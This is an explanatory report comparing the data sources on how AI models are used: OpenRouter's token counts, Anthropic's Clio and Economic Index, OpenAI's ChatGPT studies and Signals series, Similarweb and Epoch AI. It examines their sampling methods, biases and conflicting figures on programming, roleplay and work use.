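# OpenRouter and other public data on how AI is used

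## What does OpenRouter record, and whose use does it miss?

Public data on AI use show which AI models people and companies use, how much, and for what. Most of the data concern large language models, the systems that generate text in reply to text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody can observe all of this use. OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests on to hundreds of models, counts those requests. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, analyse the logs of their own products. Similarweb, a firm that measures web traffic, and Epoch AI, a research group, study use from outside, through website visits and surveys. Each source covers different people, so even careful counts can differ on what people use AI for.

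Many of the counts are in tokens, the units of text that models read and write and that companies bill for. A token is often a word or part of one. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters of English and 100 tokens are about 75 words. Software sends requests to a model through an API, an interface for programs rather than for people typing in a chat window. A first-party API is the model developer's own. A model router such as OpenRouter sits between customers and model providers, and offers one account and one API for models from many companies. Some of those models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them, so several hosting companies may sell access to the same model. Others, such as Claude, are closed and available only through the developer or its partners.

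### The path of a request

OpenRouter customers create an account, buy credits that work with any model, and receive a key, a secret code that ties each request to their account. The company advertises more than 500 models from more than 80 providers, the companies whose computers run the models.

Suppose a small firm sells a program that summarises contracts. The program sends OpenRouter a contract, an instruction and the name of the model the firm has chosen. OpenRouter forwards the request to a provider of that model, returns the reply and deducts the price from the firm's credits. If the provider is down, another can take over. OpenRouter usually chooses the provider. It used to pick mostly the cheapest, but since a recent change it also weighs speed and reliability.

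OpenRouter keeps metadata (information about a request other than its text) for every request. This includes the time, the model, the provider, the number of tokens in the prompt and in the reply, the delay, and whether the model called a tool (an outside program, such as a web search). The reply's token count includes any hidden reasoning the model generates before it answers. OpenRouter also knows the account's billing country. According to its privacy documentation, it stores the text of a request only if the customer opts in, except to prevent abuse and screen out child abuse material. The people whose contracts the firm summarises have no OpenRouter account, so the records show only the firm.

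### The running rankings

OpenRouter uses these logs to publish continuously updated rankings and a weekly data newsletter, among other things. It also wrote a long study based on the logs with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* is a public page that ranks models by the number of tokens they process. It includes free versions of models, as well as anonymous models listed under the author name "stealth". The underlying figures start on 1 January 2025 and give daily totals for the top 50 models, plus a combined total for the rest. Customers can download them through OpenRouter's *Data API*. According to its documentation, the figures cover only public traffic and exclude private models, private endpoints, and requests sent under a guarantee that nobody retains the data. Customers with confidential material seem most likely to ask for that guarantee,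 so the rankings probably understate use in fields such as law and medicine, though OpenRouter does not publish how much traffic it excludes.

The totals by model are exact, but each developer has its own tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, and OpenRouter warns that one developer's tokens are not directly comparable to another's. A model whose tokenizer cuts text more finely will rank higher for the same work. The totals by category and by language are weekly estimates that OpenRouter scales up from a sample. In the ranking of apps, OpenRouter credits a program with tokens if it sends identifying headers with its requests, as Willison (2025) explains in *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter*. Programs that send none presumably go uncredited.

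### The method of the 100-trillion-token study

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 100 trillion tokens from billions of requests. It came out in December 2025, and a preprint followed in January 2026. The records go back about two years, but most of the analysis of models and prices uses weekly totals from 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. The researchers had metadata but no text. They count a model as open source if its weights are public, and as Chinese if its developer is in China, Taiwan or Hong Kong.

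Metadata cannot show what a request was about. For that the authors relied on a classifier, an automated system that assigns each request to a category. OpenRouter runs it on a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts, in these steps:

1. The classifier takes at most the first 1,000 characters of the prompt and submits them to a text-classification service from Google.
2. The service returns one or more labels from a fixed list, such as "Computers & Electronics/Programming", each with a confidence score between 0 and 1.
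3. Labels that score below 0.5 drop out.
4. The authors fold the remaining labels into broad categories such as programming, roleplay, translation and education. Prompts that fit nowhere go into "others", which most of the analyses omit.

Consistent category labels exist only from May 2025, so the paper presents its category results as a picture of mid-2025. But it also gives programming's share of tokens for "early 2025". Either "early 2025" means May, or the figure comes from data that the paper does not describe.

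### What these choices can distort

Bias is a larger worry than sampling error, since a quarter of one per cent of a billion prompts is still 2.5 million. The first question is whose prompts enter the sample, and the published accounts conflict. In the preprint, Aubakirova and colleagues write that OpenRouter classifies prompts only from users who have agreed to share data in return for a discount. The company's privacy documentation puts the discount at 1%, but says that OpenRouter samples a small number of prompts from users in general and stores the category anonymously if the user has not opted in. An unofficial copy of OpenRouter's *Data Collection* page from December 2025 has much the same wording, so a later change of policy does not explain the conflict. The web version of the study has no passage on consent.

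If the preprint is right, the categories describe people who share their prompts for a 1% discount. That group probably includes more hobbyists and fewer companies with confidential data, though nobody has published a comparison. Most of this concern disappears if the documentation is right. The documentation seems more reliable, because it is what OpenRouter tells customers about their own data and because the preprint also describes the sample as randomly drawn from all prompts.

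The limit of 1,000 characters, or about 250 tokens, probably does more harm. Aubakirova and colleagues report that the average prompt was more than 6,000 tokens long by late 2025, and that programming prompts routinely exceeded 20,000. The classifier thus works from about 4% of an average prompt and about 1% of a long programming prompt. This matters because many prompts do not open with the user's question. In agentic use, a model works through many steps and calls tools with little human input between them. *Cache is Crucial* (2026), an issue of OpenRouter's data newsletter, reports that an agent re-sends its whole context at every step: the standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools, the files it has opened and the history so far.

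The classifier, then, probably often labels an app's standing instructions instead of the user's task. This is an inference, because Aubakirova and colleagues don't specify whether the 1,000 characters include those instructions. If they do, a coding agent that drafts an email still counts as programming, and every message to a companion app counts as roleplay because the app's instructions describe a character. Two of the study's results are consistent with this. About 80% of the tokens under "science" are labeled machine learning and AI, and "intelligent assistants" and productivity software together make up 65% of "technology". Aubakirova and colleagues interpret the science result as users asking about AI itself, but an opening line telling the model that it is a helpful AI assistant might well produce the same labels.

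Each category's share also depends on how the authors define it. They count sexual content as roleplay in the preprint, where it supplies about 15% of roleplay tokens, but as a separate category in the web version. Some prompts receive several labels, and the authors don't say how they divide the tokens among them. Because most analyses leave out "others", most of the shares are percentages of only the traffic that the classifier could categorize.

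OpenRouter measures use in tokens, which are a fair measure of the load on computers but a poor measure of how much people do with AI. A token share is a model's or a use's part of all tokens on a platform, input and output together, and it can differ widely from the share of requests, let alone of people. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. At that ratio, if programming had half of all tokens, it would have only 20 to 25% of requests. Agents widen the gap because each step counts the earlier text again. An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of context and adds 1,000 at each of nine further steps would handle 19,000 tokens of distinct text but log 145,000 tokens of input, 87% of them repeats. The example is invented, but the proportion is realistic. By OpenRouter's count, just under 90% of the tokens in agentic use in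 September 2026 were prompt text that the model had already processed.

The paper assigns use to regions by the account's billing location, though it notes that a multinational may pay for all its offices from one country. Because of how a router works, if a company in Singapore runs an app for Brazilian students, their use counts as Asian. The regional figures are also shares of spending, although the paper later describes Asia's share as one of "total token demand". A region whose users prefer cheap models would have a smaller share of spending than of tokens.

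The study infers agentic use from signs such as tool calls, longer prompts and the spread of reasoning models, and calls it "the new default". OpenRouter has since begun to classify each customer key every month as agentic, human or mixed, based on how often it calls tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly its requests follow one another. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that agentic keys produced 8% of tokens in October 2025 and 76% in October 2026. The 8% figure is hard to reconcile with the study's claim, although mixed keys may account for some additional agentic use. The rise to 76% suggests that the platform the study describes has changed a good deal in a year.

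### Use that never reaches the router

OpenRouter logs what passes through OpenRouter. The following do not:

- conversations in chat apps such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether on the web or on a phone
- requests that companies and programmers send straight to a first-party API
- requests from customers who buy models directly from a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock (OpenRouter does see the requests that it forwards there itself)
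- open-weight models that people and companies run on their own machines

The last gap, local use, can reverse a finding. On OpenRouter, models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share among open-weight models over the year. But these models can run on an ordinary computer, and Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that total use of them may have grown. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a reply on Mozilla.ai's blog, also argues that many small models run locally on standard processors and consumer graphics cards, where no API service can count them.

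Neither OpenRouter nor a16z gives OpenRouter's share of worldwide AI use, but published token counts allow a rough ceiling. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a16z's announcement of the study, reports that OpenRouter had just processed more than 1 trillion tokens a day and that OpenAI's API averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October 2025. *Beyond a Trillion*, by the investor Tunguz, puts Google at 32.7 trillion a day. OpenRouter's volume was therefore about 12% of that of OpenAI's API, and about 2.4% of the total for Google and OpenAI's API together. Its share of worldwide use must have been lower, because that total leaves out ChatGPT, Anthropic's direct customers, Microsoft, the Chinese apps and everything that people host themselves. These figures are rough, since they may not come from the same month and the companies count tokens differently. OpenRouter's volume has since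 grown many times over, so the ratio can't be applied to late 2026 without new totals from the other companies.

OpenRouter's sample is skewed as well as small, because people's reasons for using it are closely related to what one wants to measure. A company that is content with one developer's models has little reason to pay a router, so OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately people who compare models, switch between them and watch prices. This skews any figure on switching or on the spread of open-weight models. Tunguz, an investor, estimates that open-weight models make up 1 to 3% of the market, while the study finds that they account for about a third of OpenRouter's tokens. His estimate may be well off, but the gap is more than tenfold.

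Aubakirova and colleagues nonetheless write that OpenRouter captures "a representative cross-section" of how developers and end-users call on models, and that its data offer "a representative lens" on large-scale use. In their limitations section, however, they call the study "only a partial view of the broader ecosystem" that excludes enterprise use, local hosting and closed internal systems, and they describe the results as indicative patterns rather than definitive measurements. Elsewhere they attribute the dominance of English partly to the "developer-centric skew" of the user base. These statements conflict, and the limitations section is the most credible. The study is good evidence about the customers of a large router in 2025, but it supports claims about AI use in general only when another source also supports them.

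### The publishers' interests

OpenRouter earns more when more traffic passes through it. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts OpenRouter's cut at roughly 5% in *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*. OpenRouter also gains when developers believe they need many models. The study concludes that no single model dominates and advises developers to integrate several, which may be sound advice but is also a reason to buy a router. In the launch post, *The 2025 State of AI Report* (2025), OpenRouter claims "a bird's-eye view of global LLM traffic", which is hard to reconcile with a share of 2% or less.

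Three of the study's five authors worked at OpenRouter and two at a16z, which has invested in the company. Malika Aubakirova of a16z designed the analysis, carried it out and wrote the paper. The paper lists the affiliations on its first page but has no conflict-of-interest statement. The announcement by Aubakirova and Midha does not mention that OpenRouter is in a16z's portfolio, though it ends with the firm's standard notice that some information may come from portfolio companies.

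This gives little reason to doubt the counts, which come from OpenRouter's billing records, but it is a reason to judge the commentary separately. For instance, the paper infers "genuine production use" when open-weight models keep their traffic after launch, though metadata cannot distinguish a business from a persistent hobbyist. Outsiders can download the ranking totals and reuse them freely, but they cannot inspect individual requests or rerun the classifier.

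Policymakers already use the figures. OpenRouter calls its dataset "authoritative". The users it lists include the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which used OpenRouter's request counts to measure how widely models have spread, and the Brookings Institution, which cited the study in a report on AI sovereignty.

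## How do Anthropic, OpenAI, Similarweb and Epoch AI measure use?

Anthropic and OpenAI have the text of conversations on their own products, so they can study what people ask for in much more detail than OpenRouter can. Both companies use language models to read and label the text, so that staff don't have to read private conversations, and publish only totals.

### Clio's pipeline

Anthropic's tool is Clio, which the company announced in *Clio* (2024) and renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Claude itself carries out all four steps:

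1. Claude extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic, its language and the number of turns. It has instructions to leave out private details.
2. Clio groups conversations on similar themes into clusters.
3. Claude gives each cluster a title and a short summary, again without private information.
4. Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

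Suppose someone asks Claude to soften a resignation letter. Clio might record the topic as help with a resignation letter, put the conversation in a cluster on workplace correspondence and file that cluster under business writing. Clio should leave out the employer's name when it records the topic, and analysts see only the clusters.

Clio also hides any cluster with too few separate users or conversations, and Claude checks each summary for identifying details before an analyst sees it. The minimum size protects people with unusual problems, but it leaves rare uses out of the published results.

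To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic's researchers generated about 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, according to the research paper released with the announcement. Real conversations wander more than artificial ones, so Clio may do worse on them. Anthropic also compared which clusters Clio and the company's older safety classifiers flagged as concerning and found a correlation of 0.71, but this tests how well Clio spots harm rather than how well it sorts topics. The company reports testing Clio's privacy protections extensively and auditing them regularly, but says Clio might still miss some kinds of private information.

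### How the Economic Index labels work

The Anthropic Economic Index applies the same approach to work. Claude matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database that lists what people in each occupation do. Anthropic then adds up the tasks by occupation and by broad occupational group. The most common task is modifying software to correct errors.

A matched task may not be part of the user's own job. A biologist who debugs a script, for example, adds to the total for computer occupations. In a survey of Claude users, Anthropic found that managers were 23% of respondents, while management tasks were only 4% of sessions. O*NET covers only paid work, so students' coursework falls mostly under "Educational Instruction and Library", alongside the work of teachers.

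Claude also sorts conversations by how the user and the model work together. Anthropic (2026) counts two patterns as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user automates a task but comments on the results as needed. Three patterns count as augmentation: learning about a subject, improving a piece of work together over several turns, and asking Claude to check work the user has done. About 3% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 fit neither category. The terms describe how a conversation runs, so an automated conversation doesn't necessarily replace anyone's labor.

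The January 2026 edition added five measures, which Anthropic calls "economic primitives". Claude produces them by answering nine set questions about each transcript:

- Complexity: how long the task would take a person without AI, how long it takes with AI, and whether the conversation contains several tasks.
- Skill: whether the user could have done the task alone, and how many years of education a reader would need to understand the prompt and the reply.
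- Purpose: work, coursework or personal use.
- Autonomy: how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5.
- Success: whether Claude completed the task.

Autonomy differs from automation. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated, because the user hands over the whole job, but it leaves Claude little to decide.

To validate the new questions, Anthropic compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts. These came from users who had sent feedback, which gave staff permission to read them. For API traffic, it used internal and synthetic data. Neither set is fully representative, and Anthropic describes the measures only as "directionally accurate". Some outside evidence supports them. Claude's education estimates correlate with workers' actual education across occupations, and its time estimates correlate with the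 time software engineers actually spend.

Success seems the weakest of the five measures, because Claude grades its own work and a transcript often ends before anyone has tried the answer. Claude rated 67% of Claude.ai conversations as successful, against 49% of API records. Anthropic suggests that back-and-forth helps users get what they want. But an API record is a single prompt and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so a useful intermediate step could look like an unfinished task.

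Editions are harder to compare when Anthropic changes the model that labels conversations, as it did from Claude Sonnet 4 in the September 2025 edition to Sonnet 4.5 in the next. Anthropic had already found that different models can label conversations differently, though the effects tend to be modest. The share of directive conversations fell from 39% to 32% between those two editions. Anthropic suggests new product features as a possible reason, but the change of model may also explain some of the fall. Small differences within an edition also call for caution. The January report gives the share of API records for computer and mathematical tasks as 46% in one chapter and 52% in another, probably because the chapters use different denominators.

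To compare countries, Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Denmark's score of 2.1 means that its share of Claude use is about twice its share of that population. The score counts only Claude use, so a country whose people prefer ChatGPT would score low even if they used AI heavily.

### The editions, and the change to continuous sampling

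The editions differ in what they cover:

- The first two used data from January and March 2025 and covered only Claude.ai, the chat product.
- In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) used data from August and added geography and a first sample of business traffic on its own API.
- The January 2026 edition drew a million conversations from Claude.ai's Free, Pro and Max plans and a million API records, all from 13 to 20 November 2025.
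- For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic built on the same five measures with a sample from 5 to 12 February.
- The June 2026 edition covers chat, the API, and two products for agentic use: Claude Code, for programming, and Cowork, for more general tasks.

The API samples contain only traffic that goes directly to Anthropic. They miss customers who buy Claude from a cloud company.

The June edition replaced seven-day samples with a sample of conversations from every day. Anthropic added data from Claude Code and Cowork because chat transcripts "no longer fully capture" how people use AI. It also introduced a classifier that labels what each conversation produces, using more than 30 types such as an explanation, a report or an app.

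A one-week sample covers both working days and the weekend, when personal use rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations to just under 50%. But one week can't show how use varies over the year. Tax questions, for example, were eight times as common in mid-April 2026 as on an average day in May. The August and November 2025 samples were taken before and after the start of the school year in the northern hemisphere, so part of the difference between those two editions may be seasonal. Once daily sampling has run for more than a year, it will be possible to distinguish seasonal changes from longer-term trends in later editions.

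### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, was the largest study of consumer ChatGPT use when it was released. It tracks the product's growth from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Its findings on what people use ChatGPT for come mainly from a random sample of messages from May 2024 to June 2025. Accounts of the sample's size differ. OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, mentions 1.5 million conversations, while *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. The second is more plausible because the researchers sampled and labelled messages.

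A language model gave each message four labels, using a written prompt for each:

- whether the message is part of paid work
- its topic
- whether the user is asking for information or advice, "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something), or "expressing" (neither)
- the O*NET work activity it resembles

OpenAI's model labels only the user's latest message, using earlier ones as context, so OpenAI's percentages are shares of messages, while Anthropic's are shares of conversations. If a student sends 20 questions about physics in one conversation and a single request for a cover letter in another, OpenAI's method gives physics 20 times the weight of the letter, and Anthropic's gives them equal weight. The two companies also define work differently. OpenAI's prompt allows only two answers, work or not, so homework presumably counts as non-work, whereas Anthropic puts coursework in its own category.

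Chatterji and colleagues also compared the types of messages that a sample of users sent with those users' jobs and education. They did this in a data clean room, a secure system that lets researchers combine sensitive datasets but see only aggregated results.

Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post with the same title as the study, objects that the researchers validated the classifiers on just 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and that the human labellers often disagreed with one another. With 149 cases, a measured agreement of 80% would have a margin of error of about six points either way, which is enough to show that a classifier broadly works, but the sample reveals little about rare categories. The disagreement matters more, because a classifier can't be shown to be accurate where people can't agree on the right label. The blogger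 also doubts that work and non-work can be cleanly separated, since someone may learn to program partly for pleasure and partly for a new career.

The study covers only consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro), so it leaves out business plans and the API. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* lists further exclusions: education accounts, people under 18 and anyone who uses ChatGPT without logging in.

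### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI has since replaced the one-off study with a data series, Signals, which is now the better source on how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) launched it in February 2026 and promised quarterly updates. The latest version, which OpenAI described on 26 October in *Signals individual data* (2026), covers Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts from July 2024 to September 2026. It still excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent product, so OpenAI warns that the series probably underrepresents business and technical uses. Signals also omits people who have declared an age under 18 or opted out of having their data used for training.

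For version 1.0, OpenAI sampled 100,000 messages a month, close to the average rate in the 2025 study, and labeled them using that study's prompts. The topic classifier has 24 detailed labels, which OpenAI groups into seven published topics. "Practical guidance" ranges from tutoring to health and beauty. "Technical help" combines programming, data analysis and mathematics, so readers can't get programming's share alone from the published topics.

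OpenAI also protects the figures with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the counts so that readers can learn very little about any one message. The amount of noise depends on how much a single message could change the results. In version 1.0, a message could count in up to 21 breakdowns, with a weight of at most 1.5 in each, for a maximum combined effect of √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.9. OpenAI set ε, which controls the strength of the privacy guarantee, at 2 (a lower value means more privacy and more noise). With these values, its formula gives typical noise of roughly 20 messages per count, before a reduction that OpenAI makes because it works from a sample. That is trivial in a count of 100,000 messages, but even a few messages could matter in the count for one topic in a small US state.

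OpenAI publishes a separate series on its enterprise customers, *Enterprise signals*, with data to June 2026. It measures use mainly in output tokens per active user. OpenRouter's totals also include input tokens, so the two counts are not comparable. Each month, OpenAI compares "frontier" firms, the top 10% by output tokens per active user, with "typical" firms, the middle 10%. Because it ranks the firms again each time, a widening gap doesn't show that the same firms are pulling ahead. OpenAI calls tokens "an imperfect measure of business value", since a short answer can be worth more than a long one.

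### Similarweb's estimates of web visits

Similarweb sells estimates of how many visits websites receive. It combines browsing records from a panel of people whose browser extensions and apps share them, data bought from partners such as internet providers, public information from the web, and actual visitor counts that some site owners share. The visitor counts allow Similarweb to correct the other data.

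In a simplified example, a panel contains one in every 1,000 internet users and records 5,000 visits to a chatbot's site, so Similarweb would estimate 5 million visits in total. If this method finds only 80% of the known traffic on sites that share their counts, Similarweb would raise the estimate to 6.25 million. The real models adjust for country, device and other factors. The correction works best if the chatbot's visitors resemble those of the sites that share data. For example, people with locked-down office computers may seldom join a panel, so work use could be harder to estimate.

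A visit is a browser session that ends after 30 minutes without activity. It may contain one question or fifty, and Similarweb cannot see what the user asked. Counts of web visits exclude phone apps, desktop apps and programs that call an API, because these don't open a web page. Similarweb estimates app use separately, but the widely quoted comparisons of chatbots' traffic shares use web visits alone. These comparisons can mislead if one company's users move to its app sooner than another's, or if people use a model inside another product, such as a search engine or a word processor.

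### Epoch AI's three kinds of figure

Epoch AI's public dataset on AI companies collects figures on revenue, staff, computing power and users, mostly from company announcements and the press. Epoch AI has also run surveys of American adults about their use of AI. Its figures on use are of three kinds, which are not equally reliable.

Company statements are based on real logs, but the company chooses what to disclose and when. OpenAI's figure of 700 million weekly users in July 2025, for example, doesn't show how much each person used ChatGPT, and another company may define an active user differently.

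Unlike a company's logs, surveys can cover every product a person uses, including apps and rival chatbots, and can reach people who don't use AI. But surveys depend on respondents' memory and honesty, and Chatterji and colleagues say there are reasons to expect bias in what people report about their use. Some respondents may also not realize that a feature they use relies on AI.

Analysts use modelled estimates where companies haven't published figures. They might interpolate between two announced user totals, or divide a company's revenue by its prices to infer how many tokens it sold. Each result depends on its assumptions, and discounts or free use could make the second estimate badly wrong. Such estimates are useful for orders of magnitude, but they are not precise enough to show whether one company has overtaken another by a few per cent.

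### The five sources compared

| Source | Unit counted | Population | Period | How tasks are labelled | Main omission | Can outsiders download the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Tokens, input and output | Customers of one router, mostly developers | Daily totals from January 2025 | Google's classifier reads up to 1,000 characters of a sample of prompts | Chat apps, direct API use and local models | Yes, totals by model; no individual requests |
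| Anthropic | Conversations; single prompt-reply pairs for the API | Users of Claude and of Anthropic's own API | Sample weeks from January 2025 to February 2026, then daily samples | Claude matches them to O*NET tasks and answers set questions | Other companies' models, and Claude bought through cloud companies | Yes, aggregated data |
| OpenAI Signals | Messages | Adults on individual ChatGPT plans | Monthly, July 2024 to September 2026 | A language model labels each message by topic, purpose and work activity | Business plans, Codex and the API | Yes, aggregated data with added noise, free to reuse with attribution |
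| Similarweb | Estimated web visits | Visitors to websites | Ongoing | No task labels | Apps, API calls and AI inside other products | Mostly for paying customers |
| Epoch AI | Users, revenue and survey answers | Varies: companies' customers or US adults | Varies by figure | Survey respondents describe their own use | Detailed logs of what people do | Yes, for its public datasets |

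## Where do the sources agree, and where do they conflict?

Much of the disagreement between these sources comes from what they count. Take an invented example. In one day, 90 people each send a chatbot 10 messages, and each message with its reply uses 500 tokens. Ten programmers each give a coding agent 5 instructions, and each agent makes 200 API requests of 20,000 tokens to carry them out. Coding's share of AI use then depends on the unit:

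| Unit | Chat | Coding | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Messages typed by people | 900 | 50 | 5% |
| Requests to a model | 900 | 2,000 | 69% |
| Tokens | 450,000 | 40 million | 99% |
| Web visits | 90 or more | 0 | 0% |

All five answers are correct. OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT resemble the second row, OpenRouter's the fourth and Similarweb's the last.

*How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two figures for how much OpenAI's own staff use its agent product, Codex. Codex generates 99.8% of the company's weekly output tokens, but a little over 85% of the average worker's. The first figure pools everyone's tokens, so the heaviest users dominate it. By June 2026, the top 1% of daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread over several agents at once. The second figure gives each worker equal weight.

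### Programming

Estimates of programming's share of AI use range from about 4% to more than half. In the table below, the first ChatGPT figure comes from United Nations University's summary of the 2025 study. The second comes from *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the latest OpenAI Signals data. The Claude figures come from the January and March 2026 editions of Anthropic's Economic Index, and the OpenRouter figures come from Aubakirova and colleagues.

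| Product | Period | What the share refers to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | May 2024 to June 2025 | Messages about programming | 4.2% |
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | September 2026 | Requests for coding help | 4.6% |
| Claude.ai | November 2025 | Conversations on computer and mathematical tasks | 34% or 36% |
| Claude.ai | February 2026 | Conversations on computer and mathematical tasks | 35% |
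| Anthropic's API | November 2025 | Prompt-reply pairs on computer and mathematical tasks | 46% or 52% |
| OpenRouter | Early 2025 | Tokens for programming | About 11% |
| OpenRouter | Late 2025 | Tokens for programming | Over 50% |

Programming's share of use is measured in messages for ChatGPT and in tokens for OpenRouter, but this explains only part of the gap between them. Even if programming messages in ChatGPT were four times as long as other messages, they would make up only about 15% of its tokens.

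Most of the remaining gap probably comes from who the users are and which product they use. OpenAI's models, which appear in both datasets, make this fairly clear. The general public on ChatGPT and developers on OpenRouter use them for very different work. On OpenRouter, programming accounted for 29% of these models' tokens by late 2025, and technology for another 29%. The ChatGPT data also omit Codex, so programmers who switch to it are no longer counted. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that Codex's active users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

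The two ChatGPT percentages look like a slight rise, but they come from different series. In OpenAI's current series, coding help fell to 4.6%.

Programming's share of use is about seven times as high on Claude.ai as on ChatGPT, though both are chat products. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic's category also includes mathematics and other computing work. Differences in who uses the two products probably explain more of it. About 30% of respondents to a survey by Anthropic (2026) had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. The survey left out infrequent users, so it may overstate the proportion of programmers.

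Labels can also change the result within one company's data. In the same edition of the Economic Index, code and technical work made up about a sixth of what Claude produced in chat and Cowork, half the share of computer and mathematical tasks on Claude.ai in February. If someone asks why a program crashes, the task is computing, but the output may be an explanation, which Anthropic counts separately from code and technical work. The two samples also cover different months and products.

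The sources agree that programming is moving from chat windows to agents. Anthropic reports that coding tasks are shifting from Claude.ai to its API, largely because of Claude Code. Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. This raises coding's share of API records, much as the 200 requests per programmer do in the invented example.

OpenRouter and Anthropic both log API requests to Claude, so their data can also be compared. Programming and technology together exceeded 80% of Claude's tokens on OpenRouter in 2025, while computer and mathematical tasks were only 46% or 52% of the records in Anthropic's API data. But coding requests on OpenRouter are three to four times as long as others. If the same is true in Anthropic's data, computer and mathematical tasks would account for 72 to 81% of its tokens, close to OpenRouter's figure.

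This agreement is only rough. Most of OpenRouter's "technology" category is assistants and productivity software, some of which Anthropic probably classifies as office and administrative tasks (another 13 to 15% of its API records). OpenRouter's shares also leave out prompts that its classifier couldn't place. The calculation uses OpenRouter's figure for the length of coding requests, so it isn't fully independent. A breakdown of Anthropic's API traffic by tokens would show how closely the two sources agree.

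### Roleplay

Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay took about 52% of the tokens processed by open-weight models. Those models had about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, so their roleplay came to roughly 17% of the total. Closed models served 42% of roleplay tokens in the latest weeks of the study, which would put all roleplay near 30% of OpenRouter's tokens. That estimate is loose because the 52% may describe a longer period than the other two figures.

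Games and roleplay made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study, according to United Nations University. Relationships and personal reflection, a category that might include some companionship, made up another 1.9%.

For Claude, the category closest to roleplay in the latest Economic Index is creative writing. Anthropic classifies more than 80% of it as personal, and the personal part is mostly fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry. In November 2025, all arts, design and entertainment tasks made up 11% of Claude.ai conversations, and they included a good deal of copyediting. Roleplay must therefore have been a small part of Claude's chat use, unless Anthropic's classifier puts it in another category. On OpenRouter, roleplay and general questions were also only a very small share of Claude's tokens.

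Roleplay accounts for 17% of tokens on OpenRouter but only 0.4% of messages on ChatGPT, and the difference in units can't explain the gap. For that, roleplay messages would have to be about 50 times as long as the rest, but Aubakirova and colleagues report that prompts outside programming stayed relatively short.

Differences in users better explain the gap. Companies that run companion and storytelling apps need an API, and they may prefer open-weight models because these often have weaker content filters. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens on OpenRouter. Differences in labeling probably widen the gap. If a user asks a pirate character for a pasta recipe, OpenRouter's classifier may label the request as roleplay, while OpenAI's would probably label it as a request for a recipe.

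The sources cover overlapping dates, so timing explains little of their disagreement. The main unknown is how many people generate the tokens. Most of the tokens could come from a few popular apps with devoted users or from a large number of hobbyists.

### Work and personal use

Work seems to make up a smaller share of use on ChatGPT's consumer plans than on Claude.ai. Chatterji and colleagues found that non-work messages rose from 53% of ChatGPT use in June 2024 to more than 70% in June 2025. Anthropic reported that 42% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 were personal and 12% were coursework, which leaves about 46% for work.

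Part of this difference comes from how the sources classify schoolwork. OpenAI counts it as non-work, so the comparable figure for Claude is 54%, which combines personal use and coursework.

Differences in date explain less of the disagreement between sources than one might expect. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports a non-work share of 67.8% for ChatGPT in September 2026, up from 48.4% in July 2024. OpenAI restated earlier months when it enlarged its sample, so this series doesn't continue the one in the 2025 study. Joining the two would suggest that the non-work share has fallen slightly since mid-2025, which may be false.

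A gap of about 14 percentage points remains between the non-work shares for ChatGPT (67.8%) and Claude (54%). Some of it may reflect who pays. In September 2026, about three quarters of requests on ChatGPT's Free plan had nothing to do with work, but on Go, a low-cost paid plan, the share was 57.6%, close to Claude's. If paying users account for more of Claude's traffic than of ChatGPT's, that would explain much of the gap. The difference between counting messages and counting conversations could also widen or narrow the gap, depending on whether people send more messages in a typical work conversation or a personal one.

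Both companies report a move towards personal use, but the move looks weaker for Claude. The personal share of Claude.ai conversations rose from 35% in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12% and work stayed at about 46%. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to winter holidays, and says that new sign-ups around February brought in more casual users. Personal matters made up 44% of new users' conversations, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier.

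Later data show no further rise in personal use. Averaged over a week, Anthropic's weekday and weekend figures for spring 2026 put it at 39% at most, though Cowork use may lower that figure.

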